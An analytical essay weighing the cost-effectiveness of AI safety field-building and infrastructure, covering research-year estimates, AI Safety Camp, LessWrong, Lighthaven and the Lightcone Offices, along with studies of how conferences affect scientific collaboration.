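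The relevance figures came from asking the people who ran the programmes what participants worked on before and after. The modellers say this isn't a robust method for such an important input, and recommend comparing participants' publications with those of similar researchers who didn't attend. They estimate that plausible disagreements about relevance could change the results by a factor of more than 1,000.

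The ranking of the three professional programmes is better supported, because the assumed effects on relevance differ by only about a factor of two between programmes, while the cost per participant differs by a factor of 20. But the ranking depends on the social having changed someone's research. If it changed nobody's, its low cost doesn't make it cost-effective. The ranking also can't show whether events are more cost-effective than hiring, because the scientist is simply assumed to change topic, while the effect on the guests' topics is a guess.

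### Programmes for students

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The stipends are twice as cost-effective as funding the scientist, the student group is slightly worse, and the other two are much worse. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for secondary school students, scored poorly because its cost per person was very high. It also had aims beyond AI safety, which the model leaves out, and its organisers were too busy to check the assumptions. The Center tried to compensate by choosing optimistic numbers when it was unsure.

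Delay accounts for much of the reduction in the estimates. The adjustments for delay, productivity and leaving AI cut the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship by a factor of about 70, compared with 14 for the professional programmes, because Atlas participants wouldn't start research for years. Other things being equal, anyone who accepts the 20% rate should therefore favour services for existing researchers over schemes to produce new ones.

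### The price of a new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work with a research mentor for a few weeks. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated how much the camp spends for each person who becomes an AI safety researcher because of it.

They looked up 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety since the camp, but not before it. After removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%. The organisers were proposing to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, on what Holton and Yagudin took to be about 100 participants. With the larger budget and the higher rate, the cost is:

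$300,000 / (10% × 100) = $30,000 per new researcher

The four combinations of budget and success rate give costs from $6,000 to $60,000. Of the 24 past participants who replied to a survey, four called the camp pivotal. If it changed nobody else's career, the success rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%, and the cost rises to between $38,000 and $190,000. The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, was among the respondents who called it pivotal.

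In a discussion of the assessment, Holton converted the result into QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten QARYs of work over their career, $1 million produces 333 QARYs. He thought this was similar to the Center's estimate for ML Safety Scholars, but that estimate was 19. The Center's estimate for undergraduate stipends was close to 333.

Another commenter, Joel Becker, pointed out that ten years of work can't be worth ten QARYs when the Center discounts by 20% a year. Holton recalculated with 4.5 QARYs for the decade, assumed that only half of the recruits become scientists, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before they start would halve that figure to about 38.

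Even the figure of 38 leaves out the largest cost, which is the researcher's salary. The camp spends $30,000 once, but ten years of salary at $200,000 a year brings the total to $2.03 million, or 4.9 research-years per $1 million before discounting. Hiring somebody who is already available gives 5, so recruitment only looks dozens of times better than hiring when the salary is left out.

That can be the right approach. Holton and Yagudin note that if a company or government pays the recruit, a charitable funder gets the later research for free. If the recruit instead applies to the same charitable funders as everyone else, their work adds only the difference in value between their project and the one it displaces. The AI Safety Camp estimate is therefore most useful to someone who thinks the field has more money than good people to spend it on.

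The 333 figure also assumes that each recruit would otherwise have done no AI safety work for the whole decade. The check on earlier research experience removes some people who were already entering the field, but everyone who applies to such a camp is interested in the subject. If a recruit would have joined a year later anyway, the camp added one year of work instead of ten, and the 333 falls to 33. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in response to the assessment that he sees much of his own programme's effect as speeding up people who might have entered the field without it.

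Some people have attended both the camp and MATS, so adding up the two programmes' recruits would count them twice.

### A forum in the same units

The camp assessment includes a simple formula for a field's output: the number of researchers × their effort × their productivity × how well the field matches them to projects. Holton and Yagudin focus on the number of researchers because it is the only factor that can grow without limit. That matters over decades, but a 1% rise in productivity would increase next year's output exactly as much as a 1% rise in the number of researchers.

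If a forum costs $2 million a year and makes 600 researchers 1% more productive, it adds 6 research-years, or 3 per $1 million. The 1% is illustrative. Spending the same $2 million on salaries of $200,000 buys 10 research-years, or 5 per $1 million. To match that, the forum would have to make the 600 researchers about 1.7% more productive (10/600).

The figure of 600 is close to the size of the technical field in 2025. According to a count that September, organisations working on technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, and another 490 or so worked on policy, governance and other non-technical work. A similar estimate in 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The new count includes one organisation twice, omits many Chinese groups and lists 10 staff at a Berkeley research centre that has closer to 18, according to an employee. It also omits people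 who do safety research outside the organisations it lists. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. If that continued, it would now be around 750, which would lower the break-even gain to 1.3%.

The price of a research-year is harder to estimate. Holton and Yagudin collected the newest figures in January 2024. These range from $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to a base salary of $200,000 to $300,000 at private organisations, and about $1 million at OpenAI or Anthropic including shares. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent researchers, was paying about $80,000 a year per person. The Center for AI Safety assumed $500,000 for its scientist.

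| Cost of a research-year | Research-years that $2 million buys | Break-even gain, 600 technical researchers | Break-even gain, all 1,100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 25 | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| $200,000 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| $500,000 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $1 million | 2 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For researchers at organisations, $200,000 is probably too low, because salaries exclude the cost of offices, managers and computing power. The three large funders' total for 2025, about $440 million, is $400,000 for each of the 1,100 staff. This is only a rough check, because companies and governments pay many of those people and some of the money goes to other things. But it suggests that expanding the field costs more per person than a salary survey implies, which makes the forum look more cost-effective by comparison.

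However, if the next $500,000 pays for a scientist ten times as able as the forum's average user, as the Center assumed, $2 million adds the equivalent of 40 average research-years and the break-even gain rises to 6.7%. A funder who has found such a candidate should hire them. As a general assumption, though, it seems much too generous, because it implies that such a scientist is always available and short of money.

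The forum's benefit and a new hire's work arrive in the same year, so the time discount barely affects the comparison between them. The forum's 3 research-years per $1 million is therefore best compared with hiring's 5. The camp's 333 counts ten years of work for each recruit but leaves out their pay, and the social's 29,000 includes large weights for professors and favoured topics, so neither is a fair comparison for the forum.

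### Infrastructure that also recruits

Open Philanthropy's surveys suggest that LessWrong helps bring people into the field, so the estimate of 3 research-years per $1 million may leave out a large part of its value. How much it leaves out depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise and who pays them. The table shows how many recruits a year a $2 million forum would need to match ten hires at $200,000 each, if employers other than the field's usual donors pay the recruits. It uses 4.5 discounted research-years for someone who would never have joined, and 1 for someone who would have joined a year later.

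| Productivity gain among 600 users | Research-years added | Recruits needed who would never have joined | Recruits needed who would have joined a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 1.7% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Technical AI safety grew by roughly 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025. Even a forum that did nothing for existing researchers could match the research-years per dollar of direct hiring if it brought in only about 2% of those people. The recruits would have to be as good as the people a funder could hire, and newcomers take time to reach that level. If donors end up paying the recruits' salaries, the forum's advantage mostly disappears, as it did for the camp.

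If a forum is valued for the recruits it produces, it also has to compete with programmes like AI Safety Camp. At $30,000 per recruit, spending $2 million on such programmes would produce about 67 researchers. The camp couldn't use that much, since its organisers proposed to spend at most $300,000 a year, but a donor who wants recruits should probably fill its budget before funding a forum. The argument for a forum is stronger when it serves both newcomers and established researchers, because both groups can use the same moderators and software.

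Training, rather than recruitment, may limit how many researchers the field gains. Kidd believes the field is shorter of experienced people who can lead research projects than of money. At the time, MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and turned away some very capable researchers and engineers. If a forum sends MATS ten more good applicants, MATS accepts them, and the number of places stays the same, they take the places of ten other people, and the field gains only the difference in quality between the two groups.

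A forum can ease that shortage by saving mentors' time. Suppose a mentor has ten hours a week for trainees and each trainee needs two and a half, so the mentor can take four. If good written explanations reduce the time each trainee needs by an hour, the mentor can take six.

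## Experiments on meetings, shared space and shared knowledge in science

The research-year models assume a gain in productivity instead of measuring one. Measuring it would require giving randomly chosen researchers access to a forum or venue and comparing their work with that of researchers denied access. Nobody seems to have done this in AI safety. Economists who study science have come closer in other fields, mostly by studying meetings, so their results are more relevant to a venue like Lighthaven than to a website.

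### Ninety minutes in the same room

Comparing people who attend a meeting with those who don't is misleading, because well-connected researchers are more likely to attend and would probably have found collaborators anyway. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by randomising who met whom. In early 2012, Harvard was offering up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of imaging technology. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, where the organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, with the two groups swapping roles midway.

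Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people from different rooms had much the same written information about each other as people from the same room, but hadn't had the chance to talk in the session. Because the assignment was random, any difference between same-room and different-room pairs is either chance or an effect of sharing a room.

| | Same room | Different rooms on the same night |
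|---|---|---|
| Pairs of researchers | 6,702 | 19,962 |
| Pairs that applied for a grant together | 19 | 33 |
| Rate | 0.283% | 0.165% |

Boudreau and colleagues estimate the increase at 75% (the raw counts give 71%). About 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together even if sharing a room had made no difference, so the effect is eight extra pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly no effect to a 112% increase.

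The extra pairs all seem to have been between people in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. For pairs from the same area, the published counts imply a rate of about 1.3% in the same room and 0.4% in different rooms. For pairs from different areas, the rate was about 0.14% either way. The grant programme particularly wanted to connect imaging specialists with doctors who understood the medical problems, but sharing a room had no detectable extra effect on those pairs.

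Simply attending on the same night had no significant effect. Part of the case for Lighthaven is that people have useful conversations there by chance, and this result suggests that an organised session may matter more than a shared building. But it is a weak test of chance encounters, because the evening included only a 15-minute break for mingling.

The participants spent about 600 hours in those rooms, or 75 hours for each extra pair. At $100 an hour (a salary of $200,000 spread over 2,000 hours), that is $7,500 per pair, before the cost of the event. It's hard to say whether this was a good price. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as the others, and the study didn't follow the researchers long enough to count publications. Some of the eight pairs might also have applied with other partners if they hadn't met. Two thirds of all applications included only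 one person from the events, so most applicants could find partners elsewhere. Boudreau and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such events make scientists more productive.

### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. The association had already published the programme, which shows who would have attended. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared the later rate of co-authorship among these people with the rate among participants in the previous three meetings. They subtracted the change over the same period at a similar political science conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every year. This removes anything that affected both conferences, such as a general rise in co-authorship, and leaves the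 effect of the cancellation, as long as the two conferences would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Before the storm cancelled the 2012 meeting in New Orleans, 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott it because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages. If the most sociable political scientists had stayed away, the 2012 participants would have collaborated less even if the meeting had gone ahead. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the signatories differed from the average participant or went to the Midwest conference instead. The storm also stopped the job interviews held alongside the meeting, but about the usual share of candidates found academic posts that season. Still, the study covers only one cancelled meeting, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else unusual about that meeting.

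The data cover 17,467 academics. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The loss was among people from different institutions, and the study found no clear effect on colleagues at the same institution, who presumably had other chances to talk.

In a simpler calculation, Campos and colleagues estimate that the cancellation prevented 76 pairs from forming. Around 3,000 people present papers at the meeting each year. If that many attend for all four days, the meeting takes about 160 working days of their time for each extra pair. This overstates the time needed per pair, because the meeting has other purposes and the study counts only papers that appeared within a two-year window.

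#### Did anyone publish less?

A donor should care more about total output than about who writes with whom. The cancellation had no detectable effect on the number of papers participants published. The estimate is a fall of 0.010 papers per person over two years, with a standard error of 0.021. Participants had previously published 1.32 papers each in five years, or about 0.53 every two years. Relative to that rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%.

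That interval is far too wide to help with the break-even condition from the research-year comparison, in which a forum had to make researchers about 1.7% more productive to match direct hiring. Even with more than 17,000 academics, this study could not have detected a 1.7% increase in output from the conference.

There are also weak signs of displacement. After the cancellation, participants each published 0.024 fewer papers with other people on the programme and 0.018 more with people who weren't on it. If these estimates are right, other collaborations replaced about three quarters of the lost papers. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are the closest these studies come to measuring a replacement rate.

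The lost collaborations may have been better than the ones that replaced them. When pairs from the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of roughly 150. Campos and colleagues think conferences mainly help people find more suitable co-authors, because they found no sign that meeting in person improved papers already under way. But participants' total output, adjusted for journal quality, didn't fall detectably.

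#### What gets cited

The same cancellation provides evidence on how ideas spread. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) followed 29,142 papers from the two conferences. They estimate that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by about five percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. The association sent every participant a printed programme after the cancellation, so people could still find the titles, but they didn't hear about the work in person.

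Less established authors appear to have benefited because presenting helped them improve or finish their papers. Papers by better-known authors gained citations from people in the same session, which looks more like an effect of advertising.

This is evidence that a shared service can change which ideas people use. However, the study compares papers with other papers, so it would show the same effect even if every extra citation replaced a citation to a paper from another conference. LessWrong's readers also have limited time, so a post that gains readers on the front page may take them from something equally useful.

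### Cheaper contact over longer distances

The closest evidence on an online forum is decades old. Campos and colleagues cite two studies of Bitnet, an early computer network, which found that it substantially increased collaboration between institutions. They also cite research suggesting that working at a top university came to matter less for productivity, as academics relied less on their immediate colleagues for co-authors. This fits Lightcone's claim that the Alignment Forum opened up a field that had depended on private conversations. But Bitnet gave many academics their first easy way to exchange drafts at a distance, whereas anyone who lost access to LessWrong today would still have email, blogs and group chats. Adding one more website should therefore have a much smaller effect.

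Lower travel costs provide another natural experiment, since a drop in fares is unlikely to be caused by two particular scientists wanting to work together. *How do travel costs shape collaboration* reports that chemists took on more joint projects that were novel or of higher quality after travel costs fell. Good scientists with weak local environments benefited most. If AI safety is similar, a venue in Berkeley does more when it brings in isolated researchers than when it hosts people who already live nearby. de Leon and McQuillin also cite a natural experiment by Christian Catalini that found that even location within a campus affects who works together.

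Only one of these experiments, a randomised trial of CeMENT, found a gain in individual output. CeMENT is a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, and Campos and colleagues report that it increased participants' publications and successful grant applications. They compare the workshop to a small conference, but its purpose is training, so it is closer to field-building than to infrastructure.

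### From more contact to less risk

These studies show that meetings and networks can change who works together and what gets cited. None of them measures anything like a reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, which is what a donor to AI safety wants. If two researchers meet at Lighthaven and write a paper that no AI company or government ever uses, their collaboration hasn't made AI safer. In the break-even condition, the studies make it more plausible that the gain m is above zero, but they provide little evidence about its size and none about v, the value of the field's work per dollar.

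More contact may also have a different effect in AI safety. The field has only about 1,100 staff, which makes it much smaller than political science, so many of the people who ought to work together may already know each other. But the Harvard researchers worked in the same hospital system and had an online directory of one another's publications, and a single evening still seems to have led to new partnerships. AI safety also gains a hundred newcomers a year, so there are presumably many useful introductions left to make.

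### Inkhaven without a comparison group

Lightcone's best-documented result is much harder to interpret than the Harvard experiment. LessWrong posts from Inkhaven, the November 2025 writing residency, averaged 50 points in readers' votes, while other posts that month averaged 27.8. The 22-point gap has several possible explanations besides the most obvious one, that the residency improved the posts.

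The residents were already good writers, and someone whose posts usually score 50 will probably still score about 50 after moving to Berkeley for a month. The residents also chose which of their posts to put on LessWrong. Forty-one people publishing every day for 30 days would produce 1,230 posts, but only 212, about one in six, appeared there. Presumably these were the ones the residents expected LessWrong's readers to like.

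The votes may also be inflated. The residents lived and worked together, read each other's drafts and had accounts on the site, and LessWrong gives some users' votes more weight. If 11 fellow residents upvoted each post, and each vote counted for two points, that alone would explain the gap. If readers' attention is roughly fixed, popular Inkhaven posts also lower everyone else's scores, which makes the residency look better without improving the site. November's posts received about 25,500 points in total. Comparing that with the totals for October and December would be a quick way to check whether Inkhaven increased the total or only shifted votes between posts.

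The residents paid between $2,000 and $4,000 each, although around half needed financial help. The payments suggest they expected to benefit, but a writer can enjoy a residency and get better at writing without contributing to AI safety.

Lightcone could learn more from data it already has by comparing each resident's posts before and after November with those of writers who had similar records but didn't attend, as in the hurricane study. If the residents were still writing more or better posts the following spring, and the others weren't, that would be much stronger evidence than a single month's scores. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people who set aside a month to write may have been planning to write more anyway.

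### Tests that a forum or venue could run

A lottery would solve that problem. Suppose 80 suitable people apply for 40 places at the next Inkhaven. Lightcone could draw the 40 residents at random and follow all 80 people for a year. Researchers who don't know who attended could then rate each person's three best pieces. This would avoid relying on LessWrong's votes and would include work that the unsuccessful applicants did elsewhere.

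The main weakness is the small sample. With 40 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations. An effect that large would lift the average resident above 73% of the comparison group, and few month-long programmes do that much. Four such residencies would halve the detectable effect to 0.31 standard deviations, so Lightcone would have to run the lottery for several rounds.

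A conference could copy the Harvard design at almost no cost, because everyone would still attend and only the room assignments would be random. LessOnline, Lightcone's annual gathering of bloggers, drew over 600 people in 2025. If 600 people spent one session in 15 random rooms of 40, there would be 11,700 same-room pairs, compared with 6,702 at Harvard. At the Harvard rates, about 33 of those 11,700 pairs would start a project together, compared with 19 if they hadn't shared a room, and the test would have roughly a two in three chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should also ask what each pair would have worked on otherwise, and check a year later whether anything useful came of the new project.

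LessWrong is well suited to experiments on attention because its front page now has a feed that selects posts for each reader. Lightcone could choose a few hundred technical posts, show a random half of them more often, and count how many later papers and posts build on each one. It would also need to track the posts that lost readers to the promoted ones. The result would show how extra attention affects the amount of later work that builds on a post. That would help in deciding whether to pay for a better feed, but it wouldn't show what the whole site is worth.

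No realistic experiment could directly measure the gain in the break-even condition, because researchers' output varies too much. Among the political scientists in the hurricane study, the standard deviation of past publications was almost twice the average. If AI safety researchers vary as much, a simple trial that split all 1,100 staff into two equal groups would reliably detect a change in average output only if it were about a third or larger. Adjusting for each person's past work would help, but detecting a gain of 1.7% would require a test about 20 times as sensitive as the simple trial. Smaller, more specific outcomes are more practical to measure, such as how long a newcomer takes to understand a topic with and without access to the forum's explanations.

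For Lighthaven, the most useful lottery might be among event organisers. Suppose 20 charities want a subsidised weekend and Lightcone has ten to give. It could choose ten charities at random and see what the other ten do. If nine of them hold much the same event at a hotel, the venue's contribution to those events is at most the difference between Lighthaven and a hotel. If six cancel, those events depended on the subsidised space. A donor would learn more about the venue's counterfactual impact from either result than from another guest satisfaction survey.

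## Closures, substitutes and harms

Nobody has run such a lottery, but Lightcone has opened a forum, closed an office and lost its largest client, and each case offers some evidence of how people managed without the service. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because other things changed at the same time.

### Learning the field in 2017 and 2020

Lightcone's clearest before-and-after claim is that the time a newcomer needed to learn the field fell from over 200 hours in 2017 to 20 to 30 hours by 2020, largely because of the Alignment Forum.

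If 100 newcomers a year each save 175 hours, they save 17,500 hours in total, or almost nine working years. That time is worth $1.75 million at $200,000 a year, or $700,000 at the $80,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund was paying independent researchers. LessWrong and related online work cost about $1.4 million. At the higher rate, this benefit alone would cover the cost if the forum were responsible for 80% of the saving. At the lower rate, it would not cover the cost even if the forum were responsible for all of the saving, although the forum has other benefits and presumably more than 100 new readers a year.

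How much credit the forum deserves depends on what else happened in those three years. Rohin Shah credited it with much better teaching materials, but he also started a newsletter in 2018 that summarised new alignment research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019. Some of the explanations that Lightcone lists among the forum's successes were also published elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which explains how a trained AI system could end up pursuing a goal of its own, was a research paper as well as a series of posts.

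A fair test needs a comparison, such as the time it took to learn AI governance from public sources over the same period. If that time had fallen from 200 hours to 100 without a comparable forum, the Alignment Forum would account for only the further drop from 100 hours to 25, or 75 of the 175 hours saved.

Lightcone's more persuasive examples involve authors who could have published elsewhere. Paul Christiano, one of the field's most influential researchers, has his own alignment blog, but he posted his essay *What Failure Looks Like* only on the Alignment Forum. He clearly preferred the forum, and since he could have used his blog, the forum's contribution was probably its readers and their replies. Lightcone makes a similar point about Alex Zhu's 2018 guide to Christiano's research. Without the forum, Zhu might have spent the same time working out what Christiano thought, but Yudkowsky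 would not have read the guide, and other researchers would have seen neither the guide nor Yudkowsky's response.

The forum's share of the credit is probably smaller today. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who has donated to Lightcone, expects the forum's role to diminish because people now have many other places to discuss advanced AI.

### The decline of the old LessWrong

The original LessWrong stayed open without much investment. Habryka says it fell into disrepair surprisingly quickly because nobody was developing it, even though it still had servers, moderators and someone to fix bugs. He blames much of the decline on its failure to adapt to mobile phones, and thinks the present site would die within three or four years if Lightcone developed it much more slowly.

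The site's decline may have had other causes, such as its best-known writers moving to their own blogs. Those blogs were partial substitutes, and users called the scattered community "the diaspora". Nobody seems to have measured how much discussion disappeared and how much moved elsewhere.

Lightcone's figures suggest that the collapse was incomplete. It says that most measures of activity had grown four- or fivefold since 2017, to about twice the old site's peak. In 2017, then, the site still had 40% to 50% of its peak activity, which is hard to square with its reputation for being almost dead. (The relaunch late that year may have raised the figure.)

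### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone closed its first shared workspace while people were still using it. The Lightcone Offices opened in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace estimate that 500 to 600 people used the space in total, about 100 of whom had more or less permanent access.

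Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Lightcone's own staff time added about $75,000 a year. The total was $1.4 million a year, or about $14,000 for each regular member. The rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone wanted to start quickly and stay free to move. Cheaper premises would have brought the total down to about $1.1 million.

A $14,000 desk pays for itself if it makes a researcher who costs $200,000 a year 7% more productive than they would be elsewhere. One user, who came for the summer with MATS, said that being around other alignment researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned. But they were comparing the office with a place where nobody else worked on alignment. MATS would have brought its trainees together somewhere, so a plainer office might have provided most of the benefit.

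Pace was less impressed. He saw few collaborations at the office produce new projects, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought members did little to help each other grow, and that an office gave him few ways to change this, because its operator mostly provides a basic resource and then leaves members alone.

#### Why it closed

Habryka's main reason was that he no longer trusted the community he was helping. He had assumed that people in AI safety and effective altruism were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so making them more productive would be good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made his doubts much worse. By January 2023, he thought building things for this community was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify the effort or the money.

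Pace shared some of these doubts but also had practical reasons. Lightcone was renovating the hotel that became Lighthaven, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space to run it well. Running two sites would have taken too much of the team's attention.

The closure is poor evidence about whether a shared office makes researchers more productive, because Habryka closed it mainly because he doubted v, the value of the work it supported. A large m would have made that problem worse. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other users, and he became more hopeful about such spaces because they described benefits he hadn't known about.

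#### Where the users went

Lightcone announced the closure on 26 January and closed the offices on 24 March. Pace judged from his interviews that eight weeks would be enough for the resident organisations (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) to make new plans. He also offered an introduction to the landlord, WeWork, to anyone who wanted to keep their room.

A commenter under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* wrote that, as they understood it, the organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks from the same funders that supported Lightcone. FAR, now FAR.AI, did later run its own shared office in Berkeley. If the commenter was right, those organisations kept most of the benefit, but the same donors were still paying much of the cost. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the independent researchers, who had no organisation to find them a desk.

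One reader pointed out that Lighthaven looks like the same project. Habryka says it differs in several ways. It charges most of its users, which he thinks makes people less inclined to flatter the host, and it mainly hosts programmes and events. In early 2025 it had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's team, and he felt good about supporting all of them.

### MATS moves out

MATS used Lightcone's offices for free in its early years and later became Lighthaven's largest client, until it arranged its own space for the summer of 2026. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, said that most participants would spend June to August in Berkeley and a few might work from an office in London.

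Leaving Lighthaven doesn't seem to have held MATS back. MATS then advertised its first autumn fellowship, running from 28 September to 4 December 2026 in the same two cities, as part of a shift to three fellowships a year. These announcements don't show whether the research got better or worse, but a programme that depended on Lighthaven would be unlikely to have expanded in the year it left.

MATS now offers its fellows housing, meals and offices in two countries, so it can lease its own building. It had much more to gain from using someone else's when it was younger. This suggests that a venue's counterfactual impact is greatest for small or new groups, which are also the least able to pay. Lighthaven depends on revenue, so it has good reason to prefer large clients with other options.

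Lightcone still expected Lighthaven's revenue to rise slightly in 2026. To meet that forecast if MATS moved all $1.2 million of its business elsewhere, other clients would have to pay about two thirds more in total than they did in 2025. If MATS moved only the summer half, they would have to pay 35% to 40% more. Lightcone hasn't published its 2026 revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether other clients made up the difference. New clients would also bring a net benefit only to the extent that Lighthaven was better for them than wherever they would otherwise have met.

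### Posts that would have appeared elsewhere

The most direct displacement argument came from a critic in the comments on Lightcone's appeal for 2025, whom another commenter identifies as Czynski. Czynski would happily recommend donating to Lighthaven but isn't confident that LessWrong does any net good. Posts on LessWrong might otherwise have gone to personal blogs or Substack newsletters, which Czynski thinks are more visible and influential. Czynski also says the relaunched site killed several blogs and made the comment sections on others much worse.

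Lightcone's own figures don't show how much of the writing on LessWrong would have appeared elsewhere. Lightcone counts about 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments on the site since 2017, but explains in a footnote that "additional" only means that more content appeared there. If 80% of the posts would have appeared elsewhere, Lightcone added about 6,000.

Another commenter tested Czynski's claim by counting comments on two blogs, one of them Zvi Mowshowitz's. The other belonged to a blogger with ties to Lightcone, who had said that her blog now got almost no comments because the discussion had moved to LessWrong and Twitter. But in the first three months of 2017, before LessWrong's relaunch, her 13 posts had received only 62 comments, 36 of them on a single post about the US election, so there was little discussion for LessWrong to draw away.

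| Zvi Mowshowitz's posts | Early 2017, before the relaunch | *Moral Mazes* series, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 21 | 17 |
| Comments on his own blog | 284 | 259 |
| Median comments per post on his blog | 5 | 17 |
| Comments on LessWrong | Not counted | More than on his blog |

His blog was about as lively in 2020 as it had been in 2017, and LessWrong more than doubled the total discussion of the series. That counts against the claim that LessWrong killed his comment section. It doesn't rule out displacement, because he may have gained many readers in those three years, and without LessWrong his blog might have had 600 comments. The commenter also compared a well-known series with a run of ordinary posts, and didn't count comments on Slate Star Codex, the largest blog that Czynski said had suffered. Czynski still preferred the smaller number of comments on individual blogs.

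One weakness in the objection is that writers can publish the same posts in both places, as Mowshowitz did, and reach LessWrong's audience without giving up their own.

#### What substitutes would struggle to replace

Lightcone's supporters reply that a forum does more than host text. One commenter answered Czynski that discussion on X and Slate Star Codex was too disorganised for in-depth exchanges, and that Reddit's forums had either too few experts or too many novices. Kokotajlo had tried discussing AI risk with academic philosophers, but papers took him ten times as long to write as posts, then years to publish, and more years to get replies from strangers.

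The archive is the easiest part to replace, since Lightcone would find a new host for it before shutting down. Moderation is harder, because someone has to read the growing number of AI-generated submissions every day. A group of volunteers could try, but the old site declined even though it kept its moderators.

A shared audience may be the hardest thing to rebuild after a forum closes, so a substitute that suits each user can still serve the group poorly. Among 1,000 people on one forum, there are about 500,000 pairs who might read and answer each other. If they split evenly among five separate forums, about 100,000 pairs remain, a loss of 80%. This exaggerates the damage, since people can follow several sites and most pairs would never have interacted.

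#### What would settle it

The most useful data would be a count of everything LessWrong's regular authors have published, on any site, before and after they started posting there. Suppose an author wrote ten posts a year on her blog and now writes eight on LessWrong and four on her blog. LessWrong hosts eight of her posts, but her total has risen by only two. The same count for authors who stayed on their own blogs would show how much output was rising anyway.

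That would measure writing but not readership. Authors who publish the same text on LessWrong and Substack could share their statistics for both, and researchers could survey AI company staff and government officials about where they read the posts that influenced them. If they read those posts mostly on Substack, Czynski's objection is much stronger. If they found them through LessWrong, the posts might have gone unread elsewhere.

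### Making a mixed field more productive

All of this depends on more output being better. The surveys could detect almost no harm, because they went to people the field had helped. But some of the harshest criticism of the field comes from Habryka himself.

Lightcone Infrastructure claims that LessWrong has influenced the leaders of most of the biggest AI companies. It cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an early poster on the site, who credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). It also says that many of Anthropic's leaders read the site or write for it. Lightcone presents these facts as evidence of impact, but anyone who thinks these companies are endangering the world could see them as evidence that LessWrong has done harm.

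Habryka took roughly that view in 2023. He thought the communities around LessWrong, AI alignment and effective altruism had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three. He also guessed that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, had made AI much easier to sell and so attracted huge investment.

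People who agree that this brought advanced AI closer disagree about how much. One commenter under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* guessed five years. Habryka thought there was about a 3% chance that the effect was more than ten years, since computing power would have become cheap enough within a decade for others to try the same things. Another commenter had cut their estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and for that reason thought Habryka and Pace's work had been hugely positive.

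Donations made since Lightcone relaunched LessWrong in late 2017 can't have helped to found DeepMind (2010) or OpenAI (2015), so a donor to Lightcone can set aside that part of the argument. By the same reasoning, Lightcone shouldn't count LessWrong's early influence on Legg as a benefit of money it received years later. Only the site's effect on people's decisions from now on matters to a donor.

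#### What harm does to the break-even condition

In its appeal for 2025, Lightcone says that the negative effects of its wider social circle are probably comparable in size to the positive ones, "with unclear overall sign". It adds that its own work has substantially reduced the harm.

Suppose the field does 100 units of good a year and 90 units of harm. A service that makes everyone 1% more productive adds 1 unit of good and 0.9 units of harm, a net gain of 0.1. A service that prevents 1% of the harm produces a net gain of 0.9, nine times as much. On Lightcone's view of the field, the number of people who use its forum and venue therefore matters less than whom it admits, what it moderates and which bad behaviour it exposes.

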